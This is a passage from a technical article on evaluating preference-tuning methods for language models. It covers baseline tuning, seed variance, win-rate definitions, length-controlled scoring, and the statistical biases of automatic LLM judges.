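| 0.05 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| 0.10 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 19.1 |
| 0.30 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 15.2 |

LSC-DPO's 22.7% is 3.5 points higher than DPO's result at a β of 0.01 and 14 points higher than DPO's result at 0.10. Qu and colleagues use the stronger baseline, 0.01, in their main table. A paper that ran DPO only at 0.10, the value used by Li and by Chittepu and colleagues, could have accurately reported the 14-point lead.

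DPO's best result came at the lowest β tested. Its win rate nearly doubled as β fell from 0.05 to 0.01, and it might rise further at 0.005. When a method does best at the edge of the search range, the search should continue past that edge, which here would take one or two more runs.

Qu and colleagues also searched over settings for their new method, LSC-DPO. They report AlpacaEval 2 scores for eight values of its target z*, and their main table uses 0.40 for Llama and 0.35 for Qwen3-8B. With these values swapped, LSC-DPO would have scored 20.9% on Llama and 18.9% on Qwen. Its lead over DPO would have been 1.7 points on each model, instead of 3.5 on Llama and 4.9 on Qwen, and on Qwen it would have trailed ε-DPO, which scored 19.4%.

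They used separate data to narrow the target to between 0.35 and 0.45, but they don't explain how they chose one value within that range. For both models, the chosen value has the highest AlpacaEval 2 score. Each score has a standard error of 1.0 to 1.2 points, so picking the best of three equally good targets would raise the score by up to about 0.9 points by luck.

Qu and colleagues also trained every method with the same learning rate. A shared rate may suit one method better than another, so using identical settings does not tune the methods equally. The best rate can also change with the model. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) compares three rates for SimPO on each of two models and lists the best as 8 × 10⁻⁶ for a Qwen model and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for a Gemma model.

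A simplified version of the new method is a useful baseline alongside tuned DPO. Qu and colleagues tried three schedules, fixed in advance, that moved β between the same start and end values as LSC-DPO. The best scored 20.3%. Any gradual change in β may therefore produce about a third of the 3.5-point gain, with the rest depending on the feedback rule.

### Baselines copied from other papers

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper avoids having to train the baseline again. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* takes most of its comparison results from the SimPO paper, but it reruns SimPO and one other method.

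Copying a baseline score from another paper can change the conclusion, even when both papers describe the same set-up. Meng and colleagues reported 22.0% for SimPO on the Llama 3 8B base model, but Qu and colleagues got 19.7% when they retrained it. LSC-DPO leads the retrained version by 3.0 points and the original by only 0.7. The retrained version is the better comparison if it and LSC-DPO went through the same evaluation, but a gap as large as 2.3 points between the two SimPO scores needs an explanation. The retraining may have used less suitable settings for SimPO.

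### Performance away from the best settings

In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024; Findings of NAACL 2025), Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues criticise the habit of comparing a new method at its best with a baseline at its default settings. They trained Phi-3 Medium on safety and helpfulness data with DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO, varying the learning rate, the number of epochs and each method's own settings. They scored the responses with a reward model.

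With the best settings for each method, SimPO won 51.1% of its comparisons with DPO and lost 47.5%. With settings at the 75th percentile, meaning better than three quarters of those tried, DPO's win rate against SimPO fell from 47.5% to 44.3%. The two methods were nearly equal after a thorough search, but a user with time for only a few runs would probably have done better with SimPO.

Even this study tried 24 combinations of SimPO's own settings but only five values of β for DPO, so SimPO's best score had more chances to benefit from luck. The comparison at the 75th percentile is less affected because it doesn't depend on a single highest score.

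A paper that has already run a sweep can calculate how the methods compare under a smaller search budget. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest, with v₍ᵢ₎ the i-th. If a user tries k of the settings at random and keeps the best, the expected score is

$$E_k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, v_{(i)}$$

Applied to the β table above, the formula gives:

| Values of β tried | DPO (%) | LSC-DPO (%) |
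|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 | 18.4 |
| 2 | 13.4 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 15.5 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 22.1 |
| 5 | 19.2 | 22.7 |

LSC-DPO's expected lead shrinks from nearly 8 points with one try to 3.5 with five. Its main benefit may therefore be that users can set β less carefully, which is useful but doesn't mean that its peak score is higher. The calculation leaves out the runs Qu and colleagues used to find a good z*. It also depends on the range of β, and including several good values below 0.01 would narrow the gap.

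### Other random seeds

The random seed sets, among other things, the order in which a model sees the training pairs. Training twice with the same method but different seeds shows how much results can differ by chance. If results have a standard deviation of 2 points across seeds, two runs will differ by more than 2 points about half the time.

Li at first saw almost no variation. DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds because of a bug in OXRL. PyTorch's DistributedSampler shuffles the data with its own seed, which is 0 unless the developer passes another. OXRL's code didn't set one, so the supposedly separate runs were copies.

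After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods three times each at that size:

| Method | Original accuracy (%) | Mean of reruns (%) | Range of reruns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 54.4 | 53.9–55.2 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.2 | 52.0–52.5 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 51.2 | 48.9–53.2 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 49.1 | 48.2–49.6 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 38.7 | 36.9–41.1 |

The order of the means stayed the same, but KTO's runs differed by more than 4 points, and SimPO's original score was higher than any of its reruns. IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, varied the least. On the 3-billion-parameter model, two corrected DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

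Li's table for the 7-billion-parameter models still gives DPO, SimPO and supervised training a deviation of ±0.0. Those zeros come from the fault, so each score effectively comes from a single run. A reported deviation of exactly zero should prompt a quick check of the training logs, because runs with different seeds should have different losses.

### Twenty variants of DPO

Li's largest experiment compared standard DPO with 19 alternatives on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using five seeds for each method. Standard DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. ORPO, which combines supervised training with a preference term, had the highest average, 53.9%, but its 4.1-point lead over DPO was not significant. The p-value was 0.013, and the Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons required 0.0026. The only alternative that differed significantly from DPO was SimPO, which did worse, at 38.2%.

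The result is a useful warning about the many small changes to DPO's loss, but it doesn't show that they make no difference. Li states that five seeds gave 80% power to detect effects of 1 point, which can't be right when DPO's runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If both methods in a comparison vary that much, a standard power calculation at the corrected threshold gives a minimum detectable effect of nearly 8 points. One alternative, AlphaPO, averaged 8.1 points below DPO, but the difference wasn't significant because AlphaPO's runs varied even more.

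The seeding fault also casts doubt on the p-values, because the tests assume five independent runs. For 12 of the 20 methods, all five runs ended with identical losses, which Li links to this fault. Yet every method's accuracies vary between runs, and Li doesn't explain how identical training could produce that variation.

SimPO's poor result may be largely due to its settings. Li writes that the variants ran with their published defaults, but the only SimPO settings listed are a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5. The survey *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024) gives 2.0 or 2.5 as the usual β. SimPO's loss sets a target gap of γ/β between the average log-probability per token of the chosen response and that of the rejected one. With a β of 2 and the same γ, the target is 0.25, so the chosen response's tokens must be about 1.3 times as likely as the rejected one's on average.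 With a β of 0.1, the target is 5, or about 148 times as likely. The training therefore kept pushing the two probabilities apart long after the push would have weakened under the usual settings.

With the same settings, SimPO scored highest on the 7-billion-parameter model, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO and 76.4% for supervised training. Li attributes SimPO's rise from last place at 3 billion parameters to model size. The larger models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. LoRA probably didn't cause the change, because at 3 billion parameters it gave similar results to full training, and SimPO came last with both. However, nobody ran full training at the larger size to confirm this.

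SimPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is 2 points on 1,319 test problems. It comes from effectively one run of each method and depends on strict scoring of the answer's format, so whether SimPO is generally better at that size remains open. Relative to supervised training, SimPO goes from 16 points behind on the small model to 9 points ahead on the larger one, and the choice of test problems can't explain a change that large. This shows that results on a small model can mislead a developer about a larger one.

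OXRL has one author and tests one model family, trained on arithmetic problems and preference pairs that the models generated themselves. Several results come from a single seed, including those for two of the three tuned 3-billion-parameter models in the comparison with LoRA. Most of these variants are also meant to improve chat responses, and accuracy on school maths problems is a poor guide to which method does that better.

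### When full tuning costs too much

Researchers often object that they can't afford to tune every baseline. Ahrabian and colleagues used about 86,000 GPU-hours for three methods on one model, which would cost roughly $260,000 at Li's assumed price of about $3 per GPU-hour.

A search over β alone is far cheaper. Qu and colleagues report that each LSC-DPO run on UltraFeedback took under two hours on four GPUs, or at most 8 GPU-hours. If DPO takes about as long, five values of β would take at most 40 GPU-hours and cost around $120 at the same price. Cost is therefore a weak excuse for running DPO at only one β on an 8-billion-parameter model. It is a better reason not to run complete grids. Five values of β, three learning rates and three seeds for the 11 methods in Qu and colleagues' main table would need 495 runs, or nearly 4,000 GPU-hours for each model, and much more for larger models.

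Equal search budgets are the best substitute. Researchers fix the number of training runs that each method may use, pick settings on validation prompts, and report the budget with the result. The new method's budget has to include runs from its development, which papers seldom count. An equal budget is fair even to a method with more settings to search, because its users would face the same search. But it doesn't stop researchers from choosing a better search range for their own method, which they know best. They can reduce that advantage by starting DPO's search from published settings and extending the range whenever the best value lies at an edge.

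Researchers can wait until the search is over to run extra seeds, and then run them only for each method's best setting. For two methods with five settings each, three seeds for every setting would take 30 runs, while one seed for every setting and two more for each method's best setting would take 14. The final comparison should use test prompts that were not used in the search, and preferably new seeds for the best settings.

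A paper with ten baselines can focus its tuning on standard DPO and the strongest rival, and state that the others were run with published settings. For older methods, rescoring released models takes less compute than retraining them and is safer than copying their published scores, because every model is then scored on the same prompts by the same judge. Qu and colleagues rescored the released SimPO models on tests of general ability and report results very similar to those of their own runs.

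Tuning on a smaller model is less reliable than tuning at full size. A small model can rule out settings that make training collapse, but Li's results give little reason to trust its ranking of methods, so the final candidates still need to be compared at full size. If researchers can run DPO only once at that size, they can still claim that their method beat DPO with a β of 0.1, a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and one seed.

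## Win rate: opponent, prompts and length

Evaluators usually compare the responses of a tuned model with those of its baselines by win rate. Let p(x) be the distribution of prompts, π_m the model under evaluation, π_b the opponent, and J(x, y, y′) the probability that the judge prefers response y to response y′. The win rate is then

$$\mathrm{WR}(m,b) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_m(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\pi_b(\cdot\mid x)}\big[J(x,y,y')\big]$$

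In practice, the evaluator draws a few hundred prompts, takes one response per prompt from each model and averages the judge's verdicts. If ties count as half a win, a model scores 50% against itself.

A win rate means little until the evaluator has fixed the opponent, the prompts, both models' decoding settings, the judge, and the order in which the judge sees the two responses. A judge may favour whichever response comes first, so evaluators randomise the order or ask the judge twice with the responses swapped.

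Decoding settings get the least attention of the five. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on combining DPO variants, reports a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.1 for AlpacaEval 2. That top-p restricts sampling to the most likely tokens that together make up 10% of the probability, so the model picks its single most likely token nearly every time. Meng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9, so comparing scores across the two papers means comparing models used in different ways.

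### Two opponents, two rankings

Suppose methods A and B start from the same model, and an evaluator tests them on 70 everyday prompts and 30 programming prompts. A improves only the everyday answers, while B improves only the programming answers.

| Prompts | A against starting model | B against starting model | A against strong opponent | B against strong opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 everyday | 80% | 50% | 10% | 3% |
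| 30 programming | 50% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| All 100 | 71% | 62% | 10% | 17% |

A has the higher win rate against the starting model, and B has the higher win rate against the strong model. This reversal comes entirely from averaging over prompts. Within each kind of prompt, the judge's results follow the Bradley-Terry model, apart from rounding. The strong model is so far ahead on everyday prompts that A's large improvement there raises its win rate only from 3% to 10%. In a direct comparison, A would beat B 59% of the time.

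To find out whether tuning improved a model, evaluators should compare the tuned model with the starting model. To find out which of two tuning methods is better, they should compare responses from the two tuned models directly. A fixed strong opponent is convenient because each new model needs only one set of judgments, and it makes sense if the opponent is a product the new model might replace.

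Small improvements are also harder to detect when the opponent is much stronger or weaker. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small improvement changes the win rate p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a win rate of 50% and 0.0475 at 5%. The random error also shrinks, but more slowly, so detecting the same small improvement takes about five times as many prompts at 5% as at 50%.

### AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

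Most results on preference tuning come from three public benchmarks, one of which is AlpacaEval 2. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe its prompts in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* as relatively simple English instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. The November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo is both the opponent and the judge. For each prompt, the judge returns the probability that the tested model's response is better than the opponent's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

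In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built the first version of Arena-Hard, v0.1, from 200,000 prompts that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English text, then sorted the remaining prompts into 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. Li and colleagues kept only prompts with at least six of these qualities and topics that averaged at least five, then took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

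The Arena-Hard judge writes its own solution first, then rates its preference on a five-point scale. It evaluates each pair of responses in both orders, for a total of 1,000 judgments per model. A heavy loss lowers the score more than a narrow one, so a "win rate" of 20% doesn't mean the model won on 20% of the prompts.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a benchmark in which each question has a follow-up. The judge usually grades single answers, so there is no opponent.

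Li and colleagues measured how well the benchmarks separate models. They took 20 well-known models of April 2024, computed a 95% interval for each model's score, and counted how many of the 190 pairs had intervals that didn't overlap. They also scored agreement with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena. A pair counts +1 if the benchmark and the Arena both separate the models and put them in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and 0 if either fails to separate them.

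| | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard v0.1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | 80, each with a follow-up |
| Opponent | GPT-4 Turbo preview | GPT-4 of March 2023 | None |
| Scoring | Probability of preference | Five-point preference, both orders | Grade from 1 to 10 |
| Pairs of models separated | 158 of 190 (83%) | 166 of 190 (87%) | 43 of 190 (23%) |
| Agreement with Chatbot Arena | 82.5% | 90.9% | 26.6% |

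MT-Bench is the weakest of the three for close comparisons. Its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was still 89.9%, because rank correlation uses the order of the scores and ignores their uncertainty. The same weakness appears in newer work by Qu and colleagues on Qwen3-8B, where DPO and three of its rivals all scored 7.6 on MT-Bench, while their length-controlled win rates ranged from 16.5% to 19.4%.

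The gap between AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard is only eight pairs, and it deserves less weight. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from the same site that supplies the human ranking, which should help its agreement. More importantly, the 20 models ranged from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4 Turbo, a far wider range than in a typical paper on DPO variants. Separating 87% of such pairs is weak evidence that a benchmark can separate two models trained on the same data with different losses. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a record of 72 models on the 500 prompts, the models in third, fourth and fifth place score 0.716, 0.715 and 0.714, so each is separated from the next by the equivalent of half a prompt.

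Arena-Hard v2.0 changes the prompts, judges and opponent used in v0.1. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. The opponent appears to be o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The evaluation toolkit NeMo Skills uses o3-mini in its v2.0 settings, and Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* gives o3-mini a score of exactly 50, which is what a model would score against itself. Scores on v0.1 and v2.0 are not comparable, so a paper should name the version it used.

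The AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard is out of date. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, its last official table dates from 27 December 2024 and includes no frontier model of 2026. Researchers still use the prompts in preference-tuning work, as Qu and colleagues did in 2026. The old opponent is still strong enough to show improvement in small models, since their best model won only about a fifth of its comparisons. A more pressing problem is that OpenAI has retired the model used as the judge.

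### Length bias and how to control for it

Judges tend to prefer longer responses, and preference tuning tends to make responses longer. A tuned model can therefore gain several points of win rate just by writing more.

Dubois and colleagues showed how easy this is by prompting models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible, without changing their weights.

| Model | Win rate: concise | Standard | Detailed | Length-controlled: concise | Standard | Detailed |
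|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

People also tend to prefer longer responses. Frick, Li and colleagues, in *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, tested reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena and included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably picks the longer response. It matched the voters' choice on 59.8% of pairs with hard prompts, more than several real reward models did. On pairs where one answer was correct and the other wrong, it chose the correct one only 46% of the time.

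The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of how often the judge would prefer the model if its responses were as long as the opponent's. It rests on a logistic regression. For a fixed opponent, the probability that the judge prefers model m on prompt x is

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\!\big(\Delta_x / s\big) + \psi_m \gamma_x\Big)$$

Here Δ_x is the length of the model's response minus the length of the opponent's, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function flattens out, so once a response is much longer, further length has little effect. The term γ_x describes how hard the prompt is relative to the opponent's ability, θ_m is the model's general strength, and φ_m and ψ_m set how strongly length and difficulty affect the model's results.

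The calculation has four steps:

1. Fit one regression to the judgments of all the models on the leaderboard to estimate γ_x for each of the 805 prompts.
2. Keep those values fixed, and estimate θ_m, φ_m and ψ_m from the judgments of the new model alone.
3. Set the length term to zero and compute the predicted probability for each prompt.
4. Average the 805 predictions.

Suppose θ_m is −1, φ_m is 0.8, and the difficulty term is zero. On a prompt where the model's response is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's, the length term is 0.61. The predicted preference is then 40%, compared with 27% without the length term.

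Because step 2 uses only the judgments for the model being scored, adding another model to the leaderboard doesn't change its score. However, the regression has to estimate the effect of length from variation among that model's own responses. If nearly all of them are much longer than the opponent's, there are almost no examples near equal length, so the corrected win rate is an extrapolation.

Controlling for length raised the win rate of a version of GPT-4 that gave short answers from 15.8% to 30.2%, which moved it up 20 places on the leaderboard. A Mistral model tuned with DPO fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. It had written longer responses than the opponent and submitted the best of 16 attempts. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the p-value for that improvement was 0.07.

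Controlling for length can also reverse a comparison between training methods. In Qu and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B, CPO (contrastive preference optimization, another DPO variant) leads DPO by 14.5% to 13.1% on plain win rate but trails it by 16.5% to 17.2% on length-controlled win rate. Both gaps are small enough to be chance, but readers of a paper that reported only one of these win rates would not see the reversal.

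### What length control leaves in

Some sensitivity to length remains. Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with the detailed instruction than with the concise one. Part of that gain may be a real improvement, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information.

Dubois and colleagues also tried to game their own measure by cutting GPT-4's responses down to a few characters, except on prompts where it had done much better than the opponent at about the same length. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness. The plain win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. A penalty on large values of φ_m reduced the latter to 12.2%, still more than three times the plain win rate. Reporting the plain win rate and average response length beside the length-controlled win rate makes such cases easy to spot.

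The regression corrects only for traits it includes as variables, so formatting still affects the score. Li and colleagues applied the same idea to Arena-Hard in a method called style control, which has variables for headers, bold text and lists as well as length. They then told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in different styles. An instruction to give more detail raised its plain score from 44.5 to 53.5, but its style-controlled score fell slightly, from 41.7 to 39.8. An instruction to use more formatting hardly changed the plain score (44.9) but lowered the style-controlled score from 41.7 to 34.9. The correction may have been too strong in that case, since the added formatting had barely raised the plain score.

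Tone is harder to measure than the number of bullet points. In the same experiment, an instruction to be chatty made little difference, but Li and colleagues don't report testing flattery or a confident tone, and neither method has a variable for them. AlpacaEval's leaderboard carries a warning that length-controlled win rates may favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's outputs, which would share the judge's style in ways that length doesn't capture.

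Controlling for length also changes what the win rate measures. Users read responses at their actual length. If a model's answers are longer because they cover more of what was asked, the adjustment can remove some of that advantage too.

### The argument that only win rate will do

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that an evaluation based only on preference data must be a form of win rate if it meets two conditions.

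The first, preference-consistency, applies when there is one prompt and one response each from the model and its opponent. The score must then rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's response. The second, prevalence-consistency, applies to mixtures. If a model behaves like model 1 with probability a and like model 2 otherwise, its score must be a times model 1's score plus (1 − a) times model 2's score. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

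The proof is short. Any distribution over prompts and responses is a mixture of single cases. The first condition fixes the score of each single case, and the second requires adding up those scores in proportion to how often each case occurs. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_m}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_b}\big[h\big(p(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where h can be any strictly increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

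Reward accuracy and ranking accuracy fail the second condition because evaluators compute them on a fixed set of pairs that the tuned model might never write. Zhang and Ranganath give an example with three possible responses, only two of which are in the training data. A model can rank those two correctly, and so have a low DPO loss, while putting most of its probability on the third, which is far worse. This is a good explanation for why Chen and colleagues saw win rates fall while ranking accuracy rose.

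Two choices of h can both satisfy the two conditions and still rank models differently. Suppose raters prefer model A's response to the opponent's with a probability of 60% on every prompt, and model B's with a probability of 95% on half the prompts and 20% on the rest. The ordinary win rate puts A ahead, by 60% to 57.5%. If h is the log-odds, B is ahead, with an average of 0.78 to A's 0.41. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the average log-odds is the model's average reward minus the opponent's, which is what RLHF maximises before the KL penalty.

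Preferences can also be cyclic, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three models A over B over C, a third rank them B over C over A, and a third rank them C over A over B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every win rate is well defined, but the best model depends entirely on the opponent. Zhang and Ranganath prove that if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the same ideal model maximises the win rate against every opponent. The proof doesn't cover models that fall short of that ideal, such as methods A and B in the programming example, whose order depends on the opponent even without a cycle.

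Zhang and Ranganath also discuss training as a game in which the opponent improves along with the model. In the three-way cycle, a solution would be to answer like each model a third of the time, because no opponent can beat that mixture more than half the time. When the models' ranking changes with the opponent, the practical solution is to report all the head-to-head win rates in the results table.

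A win rate can hide disagreement between groups of raters, even when only two responses are compared. If 60% of raters want brief answers and 40% want thorough ones, a model that is always brief wins 60% of its comparisons with a thorough one, even though the 40% prefer the thorough answer every time. The win rate would also be 60% if every rater chose the brief answer 60% of the time, because the probability in the formula is already an average over raters. Separate win rates for each group would distinguish the two cases, provided the evaluator knows which group each rater belongs to.

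The evaluator chooses the prompts, and prevalence-consistency only requires weighting them by how often they occur in the chosen set. It doesn't correct for differences between that set and what users ask. In the programming example, A leads against the starting model when 30% of prompts are about programming, but B would lead if the share were above 43%. Arena-Hard deliberately departs from real use by taking two prompts from each topic, however popular the topic is, and discarding easy ones. Li and colleagues designed it this way because hard prompts make models easier to tell apart. When they applied the same selection to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, model rankings on the resulting 250 prompts had a rank correlation of 91.5% with Chatbot Arena, compared with 45.5% for 250 random prompts. But a win rate on hard prompts describes performance only on hard prompts.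 Reporting the win rate by type of prompt lets readers apply their own weights.

The condition on mixtures is also somewhat questionable, because it makes every acceptable score an average. This excludes any measure of a model's worst responses or of how varied its responses are, and a developer may reasonably care about both. The theorem is a strong argument against using preference accuracy as a substitute for win rate, but a much weaker argument for reporting only win rate.

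Their analysis also gives a useful yardstick for win rates against the starting model. Suppose the preference pairs come from the starting model itself, and supervised training on the chosen responses works perfectly. For each response y, let v(y) be the probability that it beats another response from the starting model. The win rate after training is then

$$0.5 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(v(y)\big)\big]$$

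When raters always agree on the order of responses and no two responses tie, the variance reaches its maximum of 1/12, which gives a win rate of 67%. A preference-tuned model that beats its starting model 60% of the time may therefore have improved no more than it could have by imitating the chosen responses.

### A check with human voters

The strongest test of an offline measure is to tune models with it and ask people which they prefer. Frick and colleagues did this for nine reward models. They sampled 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, used each reward model to pick chosen and rejected responses, and trained a separate copy of Llama on each resulting set with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then compared the nine tuned models and three untuned Llama models without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models.

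| Reward model used for tuning | Arena score relative to the starting model | Implied win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | +38 | 55.4% |
| Athene-RM-8B | +31 | 54.4% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | +26 | 53.7% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | +22 | 53.2% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | +11 | 51.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | 49.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | −5 | 49.3% |
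| InternLM2-20B-Reward | −5 | 49.3% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | −6 | 49.1% |

The 95% interval for each model's score, including the starting model's, extends 8 to 10 points either way. Only the top four of the nine tuned models scored clearly above the starting model. Four scored below it, though their intervals overlap with the starting model's. On the Arena's scale, where a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one, even the best tuned model would beat the starting model only about 55% of the time. The model tuned with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest.

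Frick and colleagues then looked for offline measures that would have predicted this order. The best was plain accuracy, the share of human preference pairs (excluding ties) on which the reward model agreed with the voter. Accuracy was even more predictive when they focused on the kinds of prompt where a reward model was weakest, reaching a correlation of 0.80 with the Arena scores. They suggest that a model in training can exploit any area where its reward model is poor. Measures based on correct and incorrect answers were less predictive overall, and maths was the most useful of those benchmarks.

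How well a reward model ranked whole models, by contrast, had almost no relation to the outcome. On hard prompts, for example, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest rank correlation with the human ranking of models among the nine (95.5%) and the lowest accuracy on single pairs (56.6%), and tuning with it gave no improvement. Errors on single pairs can cancel out in a ranking of models, but DPO trains on those pairs. In the accompanying paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), Frick and colleagues also report that *RewardBench* scores correlated negatively with the results for these top reward models.

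The correlation of 0.80 is uncertain because it is based on only nine reward models, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.96. It is also probably partly due to luck, since Frick and colleagues found it by comparing many measures and ways of combining categories. All nine models share one starting model and one training method. Frick and colleagues note that measures of over-optimization, which predicted little here, may matter more for online reinforcement learning.

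Here, the accuracy of the reward model that labels the training pairs proved useful. This doesn't conflict with Chen and colleagues' findings, which concern the tuned model's own ranking accuracy. A developer can shortlist reward models by their accuracy on human votes, tune with the best two or three, and compare each tuned model with the starting model.

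## Automatic judges and their errors

Most win rates in papers on preference tuning come from a language model acting as judge, because human votes cost more and take longer to collect. Readers usually want to know which responses people would prefer, so the judge's errors matter. These errors can reverse a result if they mostly favour one model, but do limited harm if they affect both models equally.

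### Random and systematic error

Suppose people prefer model A's response to model B's with probability p, and the judge picks the wrong response with probability e, whichever model wrote the better one. The judge then prefers A with probability

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e = 0.5 + (1-2e)(p-0.5)$$

Random error of this kind pulls the win rate towards 50%, but never past it if the judge is right more often than wrong. With an error rate e of 20%, a true win rate of 60% becomes 56%. An evaluator can make up for random error by using more prompts. Detecting the smaller lead with 80% power takes about 540 prompts instead of 200.

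Systematic error depends on which model wrote the response. Suppose B puts headings and bold text in nearly every answer, and the judge tends to favour them. On 1,000 prompts, the verdicts are:

| | Judge picks A | Judge picks B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People prefer A | 430 | 120 | 550 |
| People prefer B | 30 | 420 | 450 |
| Total | 460 | 540 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with people on 850 prompts, or 85%. Cohen's κ, which adjusts agreement for chance, is 0.70, which counts as "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80) on a widely used scale. Yet people prefer A 55% of the time, while the judge prefers B 54% of the time, with a p-value of about 0.01. If the judge had made errors at the same 15% rate on the prompts where people preferred A and on those where they preferred B, A would still have won, with 53.5%.

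More prompts make this problem worse. With 10,000 prompts in the same proportions, B's win rate would still be 54%, but the p-value would be far below one in a billion.

A judge's agreement with people only limits how large the error in its win rate can be. Let a be the share of prompts where people prefer A but the judge picks B, and b the share where the reverse happens. The judge's win rate for A is off by b − a, and agreement is 1 − a − b. A judge with 85% agreement can therefore be off by up to 15 points. In the example, agreement alone would rule out a reversal only if it were above 95%.

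Telling a judge to ignore a bias may not remove it. The Arena-Hard judge prompt, reproduced in *SP^2DPO* (2026), tells the judge to consider whether answers are helpful, relevant and concise. Meng and colleagues still suspected that Arena-Hard favoured long answers, because CPO occasionally beat SimPO there with responses averaging 50% longer.

### Significance tests on raw judge scores

Researchers often check a judge against a small sample of human labels, report the agreement, and then run significance tests on the judge's scores as if people had given them. In simulations for the evalstats package, Arawjo generated scores for groups that did not truly differ, added bias and noise to imitate a judge, and counted how often a standard test reported a difference at the 5% level. A sound test would report one about 5% of the time.

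For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement between the judge and people, measured by weighted κ or a similar coefficient, was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually labelled "almost perfect". The false-positive rate returned to normal only above 0.99. For right-or-wrong scores, higher κ reduced the risk, but a judge with a κ of 0.81 still produced false positives about 37% of the time. These rates depend on the biases in the simulation, so they don't predict how often a particular judge will produce false positives.

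A less noisy judge can be more dangerous because its bias is more likely to produce a false finding. Suppose two models are equally good, but the judge gives model B an extra 0.2 points on average. On 200 prompts, a test at the 5% level finds a false difference about 29% of the time if the differences between the two models' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and about 81% of the time if the standard deviation is 1 point. The less noisy judge would also agree better with people on individual responses.

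Arawjo demonstrated a spurious finding using 860 essays that students learning English had written on four topics. Six language models from different providers scored each essay, and the analysis used their average. Trained human raters had also scored every essay, and their scores served as the right answer. The human averages for the four topics ranged only from 3.06 to 3.15 out of 5, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.47).

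A test on the raw judge scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), and three of the six pairs of topics differed significantly. The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. After correction with the human labels, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). The judges' agreement with human labels would still have looked reassuring if a researcher had labelled 30 random essays per topic, with a weighted κ of 0.66.

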